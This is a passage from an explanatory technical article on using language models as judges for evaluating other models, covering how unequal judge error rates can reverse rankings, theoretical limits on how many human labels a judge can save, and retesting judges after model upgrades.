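If a judge has the same error rates for every model and is better than guessing, its errors shrink the gaps between scores but do not change the expected order. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.7. If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can reverse. Error rates can differ when one model resembles the judge or makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

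In this example, the judge passes 97% of both models' correct answers but more of model B's wrong ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| False accept rate | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Score from the judge | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| Corrected with the average false accept rate | 55.7% | 61.6% |
| Corrected with each model's own rate | 60.0% | 57.0% |

The judge ranks the worse model first, and correcting both scores with an average error rate does not fix the ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. A builder can check this assumption by labelling some responses from each model, including the newest ones.

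Even separate corrections may not be enough to rank models with close scores. If each score has a margin of about 6.7 points, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 9.5. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about ten times as many graded responses and labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a ranking can reverse completely when a judge grades by comparing answers with its own. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, because they are both right on 80 and both wrong on 10. Model B agrees with the judge on only 85, because they are both wrong on just 5. The judge therefore scores A at 90% and B at 85%, although their true accuracies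 are 90% and 95%.

Their proof requires two-option questions and models that are right on every question the judge gets right. Real models don't always meet the second condition, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, the ranking of the top ten models still changed considerably. Llama-3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly.

They also calculate how well high agreement protects a ranking. If a judge agrees with the truth on 95% of verdicts for every model, its errors could raise one model's score by 5 points and lower another's by 5, so only differences of more than 10 points would be safe. Guaranteeing the order of two models just over 2 points apart would require 99% agreement. This is the worst case, and a judge whose errors are similar for all models would do better.

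Other methods try to model how the errors vary. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version allows them to differ between groups of responses. *Skewed Score*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regression to assess automated graders, whose biases may depend on factors such as the response type and subject. These methods can use data more efficiently, but the builder still needs trusted labels to tell a biased judge from a better model.

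### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for an unbiased score. They measure the saving as a factor. A factor of 3 means that 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 600 labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the largest possible factor is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results for the model under test.

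Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, so the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and a judge gives 10 wrong verdicts, the judge is most useful when it fails all 10 wrong answers. But it then also fails 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes and people still have to check many cases. The factor in this example is 1.8.

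The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of labels, and covers methods that do not use the content of individual questions. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Sampling separately from different groups of responses can sometimes beat the limit, but in their tests it rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half for leading models.

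In the MMLU experiments, the judge's own answers replaced the key. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It also stayed below 2 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions on which GPT-4 judged six models.

The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, as Dorner and colleagues point out. Grading against a key is often such a case. In the test by Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 with the key was right on about 99% of responses from a model that solved only 52% of the questions. The table applies the formula to judges that are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers:

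| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Tested model's accuracy | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 80% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Without the key | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| With the key | 99% | 50% | 25 |
| With the key | 99% | 95% | 5.6 |
| With the key | 99% | 99.5% | 1.5 |

With the key, a judge can save far more labels until models have nearly solved the benchmark. In the last row, the judge makes more mistakes than the tested model, so the theorem applies again. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could save at most three-quarters of the labels.

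Key audits often meet the theorem's conditions when the share of sound items replaces the model's accuracy. In the 10,000-item example, 95% of the items are sound and the judge is right about 94.25% of them. The largest possible factor is 1.5, so estimating the share of faulty keys would still require at least two-thirds of the labels. The judge is much more helpful for finding individual faulty items.

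### Retesting the judge

A measured error rate applies only to the judge, prompt and set of cases used to measure it. At MagicSchool, when a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the share of responses that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues found that the change came from the judge, not the responses. A builder with a labelled sample can rerun the judge on it after an upgrade and find such a problem before publishing scores.

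According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's published advice on auditing judges is to check whether a judge gives the same score when shown the same output again, compare its verdicts with those of human experts using a measure corrected for chance, and use several judges.

Repeated runs can show that a judge's instructions are ambiguous, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. It also helps to test whether verdicts change with something that should not matter, such as the order of two responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7.

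Correcting for chance is sound, but a single statistic does not show whether the judge's errors are false accepts or false rejects. If the four errors in the *D3-Gym* test had been false accepts instead of false rejects, kappa would have been the same. The builder should report both error rates with their intervals, since the correction formula also uses both rates.

For the third part, Google suggests giving separate judges separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. It also suggests having at least two different models judge the same outputs, which can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. A sudden rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but steady agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the models may share mistakes. The builder should therefore keep adding human labels,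 especially for responses from new models, whose errors may be harder for the judge to catch.
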